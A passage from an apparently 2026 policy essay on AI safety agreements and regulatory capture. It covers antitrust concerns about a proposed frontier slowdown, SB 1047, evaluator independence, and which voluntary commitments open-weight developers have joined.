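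| Can newcomers join? | Only if the members let them | Yes, if they meet a published standard |
| Who audits it? | The members, or someone they can dismiss | Someone who doesn't depend on them |
| Are the terms public? | No | Yes, including the reasons for each pause |
| When does it end? | When the members choose | On a set date, or when models pass set tests |

The September proposal would not fix prices or divide up customers, as the most familiar kind of cartel does. Under Amodei's three steps, Anthropic and OpenAI could still undercut each other and compete for the same clients. Even the subscribers complain about slower improvement, not higher prices. But pace is one of the main things AI developers compete on, so an agreement about pace alone could still harm customers.

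The sacrifice is harder to judge. Each lab would give up the extra revenue from releasing a better model sooner, and would give published models time to catch up. But a leader loses less than a challenger when everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was winning the race and boasting to investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders would also bear part of the burden, because the third step keeps the chip export controls that hold back Chinese developers of open-weight models.

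A newcomer could easily adopt the first step. A company can invite evaluators into its office and still release its weights, so Moonshot could do it too. The second step is less certain, because a start-up might have to follow limits it had no part in choosing if a few large companies and governments set the pace together.

Auditing is the weakest point, because a lab that volunteers for inspection can choose its inspector. Sacks objected that METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Whether or not that is fair to METR, an auditor that answered to a court or regulator would be more convincing, particularly if open-weight developers could also bring complaints to it.

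The proposal was public, which is unusual for a cartel, but the discussions Lehane mentioned were not. The companies could address much of the suspicion by publishing what they discussed, without technical details that would help an attacker.

The plan also lacks a clear end. Amodei's November summary gives no date or test for returning to normal speed. Anthropic set itself a higher standard in June, when it said a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A slowdown without those terms could last as long as its members found it useful.

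The evaluators are the least cartel-like part of the September proposal, and the labs can admit them without a waiver. A waiver for sharing warnings about dangerous models would also be fairly safe if the companies had to keep records that regulators could inspect. A broad exemption for a slowdown would deserve the suspicion it attracted, because the members could decide how long customers waited for better models and would have a strong incentive to bring competitors outside the agreement under the same limits. Legislation could provide the independent auditor, the published terms and the end date. But companies can lobby for a statute that suits them, which is why Sacks accused the labs of seeking regulatory capture as well as a cartel.

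## Regulatory capture and sincere safety rules

A law that required developers to test their models or slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, but the closed labs would lobby over its wording. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is made to serve the industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. It is harder to identify than a cartel because companies are allowed to ask for laws that benefit them, and those laws may also benefit the public.

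### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and benefit most from it. A government can give an industry money, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. His example of a substitute was margarine, which butter producers wanted to suppress. A few producers each gain a lot from such a rule while millions of shoppers each lose a little, so the producers lobby harder. Open-weight models threaten closed labs much as margarine threatened butter producers.

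Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, since almost any rule an industry likes could count as capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser has to explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the regulation still helps but less than it should.

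Under this test, nobody can show that a safety law is captured without first deciding how dangerous the models are. A law requiring biological tests mostly protects Anthropic from competition if open-weight models will never help anyone start a pandemic, but however much Anthropic earns from it, the law is overdue if the models could do so within a year or two.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere campaigners and profiteers can support the same rule. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to speak to each other, and politicians could please both while talking only about morality.

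An AI executive could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, sincerely afraid of what published models might do and likely to profit from restricting them. The details of a rule reveal more about which motive shaped it than the executive's sincerity does. Only a Baptist would also be glad to see the police arrest bootleggers. Restrictions that the safety argument doesn't need, or exceptions that it can't explain, suggest a bootlegger's influence.

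A company can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as its rivals' costs rise more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). In the market from the cartel example, the closed labs supply a unit for 10, hosts sell a slightly worse open-weight model at 20, and customers will pay 15 more for the closed model.

| Rule | Labs' cost | Hosts' price | Labs' price | Units the labs sell | Labs' profit |
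|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 35 | 65 | 1,625 |
| Adds 5 to everyone's costs | 15 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Adds 5 to the labs' costs and 15 to the hosts' | 15 | 35 | 50 | 50 | 1,750 |

The labs lose money if the rule costs everyone the same amount per unit, but they gain if it costs the hosts three times as much. A lab that says "this rule would burden us too" may be telling the truth and still gain from it.

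Fixed costs are uneven in a different way, because they take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Suppose every developer has to pay $5 million for a safety audit. A lab earning $17 billion a quarter would spend about 0.03% of one quarter's revenue, while a start-up earning $20 million a year would spend 25% of its annual revenue. The start-up would probably have to raise money from investors to pay the auditor.

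Erick Erickson used this argument against Amodei in a Patriot Post column that he said Anthropic's Claude had written, with only a few edits from him. The column recommends legal liability instead of audits, because liability grows with what a product does. That would help a start-up with few customers, but liability can be much worse than an audit for a company that publishes weights.

### Duties that open-weight developers can't meet

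Some safety duties are routine for a closed lab and close to impossible for an open-weight developer.

| Duty | Closed lab | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor users | Can check requests on its own servers | Can't see who runs a downloaded copy |
| Shut a model down | Can switch off its service | Can switch off only its own copies |
| Answer for altered copies | Controls any changes that customers make | Can't prevent changes or find out about most of them |

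A law could impose these duties on every developer in the same words and still make publishing weights too risky. The duty to answer for altered copies is probably the most serious, because a developer can't limit its liability after release. Sacks wanted the labs to rely on product liability, and he also defends open models. Those positions are consistent only if courts excuse a developer when someone else has substantially altered its model, as American courts often do for makers of ordinary goods. A court might not excuse a developer that knew how easily people could remove the model's refusals.

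None of this proves that a closed lab is behind such duties. A campaigner who worries about bioweapons would want them too, because nobody can monitor or recall a downloaded copy. The table lists advantages that closed labs have over their competitors, and these are also the reasons people think open weights are dangerous.

### California's SB 1047

The best test case so far is SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire an independent auditor every year and be able to shut the model down.

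A start-up earning $20 million couldn't have trained a $100 million model, so the audit would not have cost it anything. For a developer that spent $100 million on training, a $5 million audit would have added 5% to that cost. The bill was therefore a poor way to crush small developers with paperwork. It could still have hurt them indirectly, because many start-ups build on weights that larger companies publish, and those companies might have stopped publishing them.

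Open-weight developers had good reason to worry about early drafts of the bill, which critics read as requiring developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Wiener amended the bill to limit this duty to copies under the developer's control. He also limited developers' responsibility for altered models. Anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model, and used enough computing power, would have become responsible for the result. Otherwise, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that altered copies didn't cause a catastrophe.

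Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so before publishing Llama, Meta would have had to consider what criminals might do with a modified version. Closed labs had much less to fear from that clause. But the clause addressed a real hazard, and the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Meta could have argued that it had tested modified versions and found them no more useful to criminals than a search engine.

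The companies' positions don't fit a simple story of capture by closed labs. OpenAI and Google, two of the three largest closed labs, opposed the bill, as did Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The exemption that protected start-ups was therefore one of his reasons for the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, and its heaviest requirements apply only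 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Exemptions like these only partly weaken the accusation of capture, because they protect start-ups and universities, which closed labs have little reason to fear. The rules still apply to Meta or a Chinese developer that trains a model near the frontier, and free models from those companies limit what closed labs can charge.

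### Sacks, Ball and the official warnings

A post that OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, is awkward for the closed labs. In the post, which onusoz (2026) reposted in full, Ball guessed that the Trump administration would eventually decide to discourage companies from using Chinese open-weight models by creating "large amounts of regulatory risk". Agencies could do this without a ban, he wrote, by issuing guidance that "needn't be that well justified" but would make banks and other regulated companies nervous, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors.

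Earlier that day, Sacks had warned about "companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement to Axios for *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He now asked whether Ball was advocating that, to the benefit of Ball's new employer. Ball answered that he wasn't proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" as a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, joined in with personal insults and said that agencies had used a "democratic process" to stop their employees from using Chinese AI.

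Parts of the post support Ball's defence. He worded it as a forecast, called banning open source one of the dumber ideas in AI policy, and said he might be fine with publishing models that carried K3's level of risk. It reads more like advice, though, where he describes a "happy middle ground" with enough regulatory risk to frighten regulated companies but not enough to stop the big cloud companies from hosting the models.

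Ball believed that models like K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous. The policy he described would therefore have restricted competition much more than it improved safety. Such a rule would largely meet Carpenter and Moss's test if OpenAI had lobbied for it and agencies had adopted it, but nobody has shown that either happened. Officials also already had the idea before Ball described it. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered a warning about Chinese labs the year before, according to an Axios report that Interconnects quoted.

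Sacks also criticized Anthropic, saying on a podcast later in July that it "doesn't want to have the competition". He said that calling Chinese models tainted by theft would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, because American companies build on them. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he cited the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines, which he said had both trained further versions of Kimi K2.5.

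Amodei came out against a ban a day or so after that report, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that the company just wanted to ban everything that made those models good. The charge is strongest against Amodei's call for a crackdown on distillation, which makes competing models better whether or not they are dangerous. He defends the crackdown as a way to keep an authoritarian government from catching up. Anthropic therefore has both a principled and a commercial reason to support the measure, whereas the Sunday closing law had different supporters for each reason.

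### A rulebook for a few companies

The White House's framework for testing closed models raises a different problem, because the public can't read it. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said a variety of smaller companies attended alongside large ones such as Microsoft and Meta. Some small companies evidently attended, but most of the industry had to rely on leaks.

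Even after the leaks, outsiders didn't know where the thresholds were or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. The president's order in June had put the head of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models counted, and had allowed officials to classify the benchmarks they used.

Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had approved. A bank's lawyers could well think that way, even though the review is voluntary and the government never intended it as a recommendation. But leaving open-weight models out of the review, which can take up to 30 days, also spares their developers that time and could help them catch up.

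That delay is expensive for closed labs. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball had pointed out in June that these labs make their money in the few months before competitors match a new model, and that every week of delay shortens that period. If open-weight developers are four months behind and keep to their own schedule, a 30-day wait removes about a quarter of a closed lab's lead. If closed labs had captured the policy, they would presumably have arranged for their competitors to wait too.

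The secrecy is still a serious fault. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" developing. The June order says the framework isn't a mandatory licence. No public evidence shows that the labs asked for secrecy, so the framework doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test. But the secrecy also makes that test hard to apply, since nobody can compare a rule with the public interest without reading it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to move oversight to a civilian agency, wanted that oversight to be somewhere it "can be seen and questioned".

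### Is METR independent?

Capture can also happen through the experts a government or company relies on. Others besides Sacks have questioned METR, the evaluator that Amodei had proposed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on several evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

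*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made the case in more detail. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought the rules for accountants would disqualify many of its people, since an auditor normally can't examine someone they have lived with or dated. Gyges also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

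In November, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traced the funding of METR and eleven other organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just published a letter calling for independent evaluators. He mapped a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. His map shows connections but does not show that any results were biased, and he says he made it with a lot of help from AI and may have made mistakes. But he argues that evaluators also need the public to see them as independent, and METR's own policy supports him, because its test of a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

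METR says it is funded by donations, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and discloses any remaining ones in its reports on companies. The labs have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it needs for its work.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, although Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings.

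Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is much further from effective altruism than METR, but Anthropic pays it. Anthropic conceded that money from a common pool or the government would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose business depends on open-weight models. Hugging Face would have its own bias, but nobody could easily accuse it of protecting closed labs, and a finding that it and METR agreed on would be hard to dismiss.

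An evaluator's ties matter more when its judgement affects other companies. Six evaluators at Anthropic can't stop Moonshot or Meta from publishing anything. If they are too friendly with Anthropic, they will probably write too lenient a report on it. The danger for open-weight developers would come from a law that let the same evaluators decide which models anyone could release. Such a law would need stricter rules on conflicts of interest than a voluntary arrangement does.

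### Lobbying for less regulation

Companies often want less regulation, though most of these accusations assume they want more. Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens the rules that apply to it.

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen described companies shaping which problems officials worked on, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive.

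Interviews with 17 people can show how companies might influence policy, but not how often they succeed. The study also came out before open-weight models got close to the frontier. Even so, the experts interviewed mostly feared the opposite of what Sacks fears. Their third worry, that a government focused only on catastrophes might neglect competition, comes closest to his complaint.

The companies that defend open weights also have plenty of money at stake. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone speaking out against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. She pointed out that closed labs are trying to design their own chips, so Nvidia may depend more on customers who run open models. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Sacks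 is a venture capitalist, and cheap models help many start-ups.

Some of them have asked the government for money as well as freedom. Ball wrote in his July post that, when he worked in the White House, a surprising number of people lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would have used it to train models at public expense and then given the models away. Ball now works for a company that those models would compete with, so he has a reason to make the idea sound absurd. But a subsidy was the first benefit on Stigler's list. A public data centre could be good policy or a gift to start-ups, just as a testing law could be good policy or a gift to Anthropic.

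Closed labs don't all want the same safety rules. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill, Axios reported. Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI's version had neither provision. Anthropic may have hoped that regular tests would burden its competitors more, and OpenAI may have preferred a law that imposed few requirements on it. Each company's position could be sincere or self-interested, and a company's support for a version doesn't establish that it was better for Massachusetts.

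A supporter of open weights who accepts some of the safety case can ask for a rule that a bootlegger wouldn't like. For example, every developer could pay 0.03% of its revenue into a common fund for audits, instead of a fixed sum. The start-up earning $20 million a year would owe $6,000 a year, and the lab earning $17 billion a quarter would owe about $20 million a year, enough for four of the $5 million audits. The fund could choose the auditors, so no lab would pay its own auditor.

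Liability is harder to fix, because a developer that releases open weights does create a risk it can't control later. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, which generally means legal protection for anyone who meets set conditions. One condition could be testing the model with its refusals removed before publishing it. A company that sincerely wanted safer models should be able to accept that condition, even if it then had to compete with a developer that had passed the test.

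## From suspicion to refusal: which agreements open-weight developers join

Unlike a law, a voluntary safety agreement binds open-weight developers only if they consent to it. They can consent even if they distrust the other parties, just as trade unions regularly sign contracts with employers they distrust. A developer who thinks closed labs have too much power therefore needs further reasons to refuse an agreement with them.

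### Why a supporter of open weights might refuse

People who publish weights rarely get to write the terms of agreements. The July 2026 petition for tools to pace AI development came from employees of frontier developers, so it left out volunteers at EleutherAI. Senior executives were among the signatories, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that when the White House drew up its private framework for testing closed models, even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit their models.

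The terms may also assume that a developer can monitor and withdraw its model. An open-weight developer can meet any requirement that applies before release, such as testing for dangerous abilities. But if the agreement also requires control over copies in use, the developer has to stop publishing weights or break the agreement.

Some safeguards do suit open weights, such as filtering dangerous information out of the training data. EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in a 2025 paper, *Deep Ignorance*. Fortune (2025) reported that filtering made the safeguards harder to tamper with and didn't noticeably hurt the model's overall performance. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An agreement that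 gave credit for filtering would include a safeguard that open-weight developers can carry out.

Signing an agreement also gives it legitimacy. After six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A supporter of open weights who thinks a few companies shouldn't govern AI may not want to help them look fit to do so. Non-profits have particular reason to be careful, because their names would make a deal between companies look more like a public institution.

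The most serious worry is that an agreement could cause the concentration of power that open weights are supposed to prevent. A pause among closed labs won't last long unless someone also restrains the developers who are catching up. A post defending Anthropic, archived by the newsletter The Code, denies that the company wants to restrain them. It says Anthropic prefers pacing that limits only the very best models and leaves challengers free to catch up, "including open-weights". It adds that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation.

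If pacing worked that way, supporters of open weights should welcome it. Open-weight developers are about four months behind, so a year-long pause at the frontier could close the gap. But their models would then be at the frontier too, and the labs would have to either let them publish something more capable or extend the limits to them. Before signing anything, supporters can reasonably ask which the labs intend.

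### Free-riders and objectors

A developer that stays out of an agreement may be a free-rider or an objector. A free-rider wants the agreement to exist and gains from it while avoiding its burdens. Moonshot would probably win customers if its American competitors paused and it didn't. An objector would prefer no agreement at all, so the two rank the outcomes differently. In this example, higher numbers are better.

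| Outcome | Free-rider | Objector |
|---|---|---|
| The others agree and this developer stays out | 4 | 2 |
| The others agree and this developer joins | 3 | 1 |
| There is no agreement | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the agreement will collapse with probability *p* if the developer refuses, and treat the scores as amounts that can be averaged. Refusing is then worth this much to a free-rider:

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

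Joining is worth 3, so the free-rider should join if *p* is more than one in three. For an objector, refusing is worth

2(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 2 + *p*

Joining is worth only 1, so the objector should refuse whatever *p* is.

| Chance that refusal causes collapse | Value of refusing to a free-rider (joining is worth 3) | Value of refusing to an objector (joining is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 |
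| 25% | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 |

Warning a free-rider that the agreement will fail without it is therefore a good way to get it to join, but the same warning gives an objector more reason to stay out.

Verification has a similar limit. Inspectors can stop a free-rider that has signed from secretly training a new model, and they can reassure other members that no one is cheating. But an objector fears that the agreement will work as written, so better enforcement makes joining less attractive.

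A large enough penalty for staying out can force an objector to sign. In this example, the penalty has to exceed 1 − 3*p* to get a free-rider to sign and 1 + *p* to get an objector to sign. If *p* is 25%, that is 0.25 for the free-rider and 1.25 for the objector, five times as much. A government would probably have to impose the penalty, and if the closed labs had asked for it, they would be doing what the objector suspected them of.

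Better terms can win over an objector without force. They could include a guaranteed right to publish any model that passes an agreed test, votes for developers outside the closed labs, or a fixed end date. If such terms raise the value of joining from 1 to *x*, the objector should join when *x* is more than 2 + *p*. If its refusal would make no difference, *x* only has to be above 2. If the agreement can't survive without it, *x* has to be above 3, so the objector must prefer the agreement to having none. The developers whose cooperation matters most therefore need the best terms.

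Offering an exemption is one way to tell a free-rider from an objector. A free-rider will accept it and stop complaining, but an objector will keep campaigning against the agreement. But the test can't show whether an objector is principled. At a conference in September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against slowing AI development and told the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, so a slowdown could hurt it even if the agreement exempted its own models.

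Many supporters of open weights probably don't fit either column, because their ranking depends on the terms. They might oppose a pause that three closed labs control but prefer a public, time-limited one to no pause. The labs may turn them into objectors by treating them as free-riders and threatening penalties.

### What open-weight developers have joined

Since 2023, developers that publish weights have joined several safety initiatives, all of which left them free to decide what to publish. The table lists some of the developers and groups involved.

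| Initiative | Joined | Did not join | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Meta, Nvidia, Stability AI | Mistral, EleutherAI, Hugging Face | The company decides, after considering security risks |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Meta, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | DeepSeek, Alibaba | The company decides, using its own risk thresholds |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Mistral, Pleias | Meta | The company decides, within EU law |
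| Open Secure AI Alliance, 2026 | Nvidia, Mistral, EleutherAI, Nous Research, Hugging Face | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | No limits |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Meta, Nvidia, SpaceXAI | Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek | None of the four layers of controls limits it |

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test new models, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Meta was one of them, and signed three days after publishing the weights of Llama 2. The companies agreed that developers should release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks, which left the decision with Meta. The commitments also applied only to models more capable than the best then available, and Llama 2 was not. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Stability AI, signed in September.

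The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter. The sixteen initial signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. In February 2025, Meta, then the best-known publisher of open weights, published its own framework, which ruled out releasing any model that Meta itself judged to be high-risk. Mistral and Zhipu had also signed the commitments but didn't publish frameworks by the deadline that month.

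The European Union's code of practice is a better test because it is more demanding and is backed by a law. Independent experts wrote it with input from about a thousand participants, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't forbid them to publish a model's weights, and once they do, they no longer have to protect those weights from theft.

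Mistral signed, and so did Pleias, a small French developer of open models whose systems are far too small to fall under the safety chapter. Meta refused. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law it was meant to help companies follow. Meta could also comment on the drafts, so being consulted is not enough to make a company sign.

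Mistral and Meta both published weights, so the code's treatment of open weights can't easily explain why they disagreed about it. Their business interests probably explain more. Mistral sells to European companies and governments that care about compliance, while Meta had been fighting European regulators for years. Even so, Mistral's chief executive had joined other business leaders that month in asking the EU to delay parts of the underlying law.

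Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with nearly 40 companies to build open tools for computer security. It isn't a safety agreement in the sense used here, because its members don't promise to test, delay or limit their models. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the first list of members. Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that those developers needed to take part and that the industry needed rules on liability for agents that exceed their instructions.

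By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines for sharing information about AI incidents. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a system for collecting confidential reports of incidents and near misses, telling the people affected, and publishing advice on how to prevent recurring failures. The system suits open weights because anyone who runs a copy of a model can report a problem without the developer having to monitor its users, but it wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

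Supporters of open weights should also expect some suspicion of their own alliance. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments stepped in. People make much the same complaint about closed labs.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new official term for AI. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for it, and the other five sent their chief executives. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

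- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls independently.
- **A board committee** of independent directors to oversee all of this and receive the auditors' reports.

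The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

An open-weight developer could adopt the last three layers without changing how it releases models, but part of the first is harder. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Meta can keep that promise for models on its own servers, but not for every copy that strangers have downloaded and altered. The Accord is easy to combine with open weights if the promise covers only accidents under the developer's control. If it covers altered copies, publishing weights would be very risky for any company that took the promise seriously.

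Meta evidently didn't think it had promised to stop publishing, since it released the weights of Muse Spark Open the next month. Nvidia continues to support open models. The alliance's announcement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, describes a plan by SpaceXAI to publish the weights of its Grok models. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk had also backed Amodei's call within hours. A company can apparently favour both open weights and slower frontier development, at least when it hasn't been asked to give anything up.

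The Accord required little of the six companies, which already followed several of its practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). It also didn't require anyone to slow down, which helps explain how Huang could sign it two weeks after arguing for speed.

Someone who fears concentrated power should probably worry more about the regular meetings than about the four layers. The signatories left open the possibility that their measures would eventually become law. If they do, six large companies will have helped write rules for developers that didn't attend the meetings. Meta and Nvidia could defend open weights there, but they would be defending their own businesses and might neglect the needs of a university or a small non-profit.

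### What the record leaves open

Open-weight developers have often joined agreements that let them keep control over what they published. This may be because they will cooperate on safety as long as nobody restricts their releases, but it is equally consistent with companies signing almost anything that requires little of them. Nobody has asked these developers to join a voluntary agreement that gave outsiders a veto over their weights, so we don't know whether they would refuse one.

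The EU code comes closest to distinguishing between the two explanations, because it was fairly demanding but let developers decide whether to publish their weights. Mistral accepted it and Meta didn't, but the two companies have such different interests in Europe that their choices aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

The absence of Chinese developers from most of the lists is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign the Seoul commitments, but both signed safety commitments from a Chinese industry association in December 2024. They may have been more willing to make promises to their own government and industry than to foreign ones. The White House was unlikely to invite Moonshot in September, two months after officials had accused it of copying an American model.

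The signatories are also mostly companies with a lot to gain or lose. The groups with the clearest principles, such as EleutherAI, Nous Research and Hugging Face, were seldom asked to make such commitments. The White House and Seoul commitments were mainly for companies building the most capable models, and a group without such a model has nothing to pause. An agreement could still harm these groups. Nous Research, for example, has built much of its work on weights that larger developers published, so a deal that stopped those developers from publishing would leave it with ageing models.

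None of the three appears to have taken a public position on pacing the frontier. Their other statements suggest that they would respond differently.

Nous Research wants powerful AI to be "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few", and its mission includes the "unrestricted availability and use" of open models. Taken literally, that mission rules out any agreement that lets someone block a release or forbid a use. This makes Nous the most likely of the three to object, although a mission statement doesn't prove what the group would do if it faced a specific danger.

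EleutherAI seems more flexible. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, warned US senators in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* (2023) about a trend towards secrecy and privatisation in AI research, and asked for more public funding of open research, partly for safety. But EleutherAI has never held that everyone should publish everything, and it has withheld some of its own findings because they might be dangerous. Its work with the British government on filtered training data also shows that it will cooperate with a state on safety when the result improves open models.

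Hugging Face has been more conciliatory still. Even after the July break-in, it didn't ask closed labs to drop their safeguards, and it has since discussed becoming an evaluator for Anthropic. It also has a commercial reason to want agreements that don't restrict open models.

All three are now on Nvidia's list of alliance partners. The alliance's announcement supports "rigorous evaluation" and "clear rules against malicious misuse" but opposes blanket restrictions on open frontier AI, partly because such restrictions could concentrate power in a few closed providers. Joining suggests that these groups will work with large companies on safety if they can keep publishing, though it doesn't commit them to everything in Nvidia's announcement.

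### Jake Gold's counter-proposal

Some supporters of open weights want AI development to slow down but don't trust an agreement to do it. On 12 September, hours after Amodei called for a slower pace, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asked him to instead support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any AI model they offer to the public. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights, and OpenAI Astra's, on the day each model launched.

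The law wouldn't cover internal or research models, and governments could still access unreleased ones. Gold believes Amodei is sincere and praises him for giving things up on principle. But he expects all the usual proposals, including embedded evaluators, compute thresholds and antitrust waivers, to end in regulatory capture. The leading labs would help write them because nobody else understands the technical details well enough. Each new incident would then lead to another rule that a large company could afford to follow and a small one couldn't. Gold thinks his own law would leave "nothing in it to game or dodge".

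He doesn't explain in detail how the law would slow the frontier, but the likely mechanism is financial. A closed lab recovers the cost of training a model by selling something nobody else can offer. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until competitors match it four months later. The lab profits by $1 billion, ignoring later earnings.

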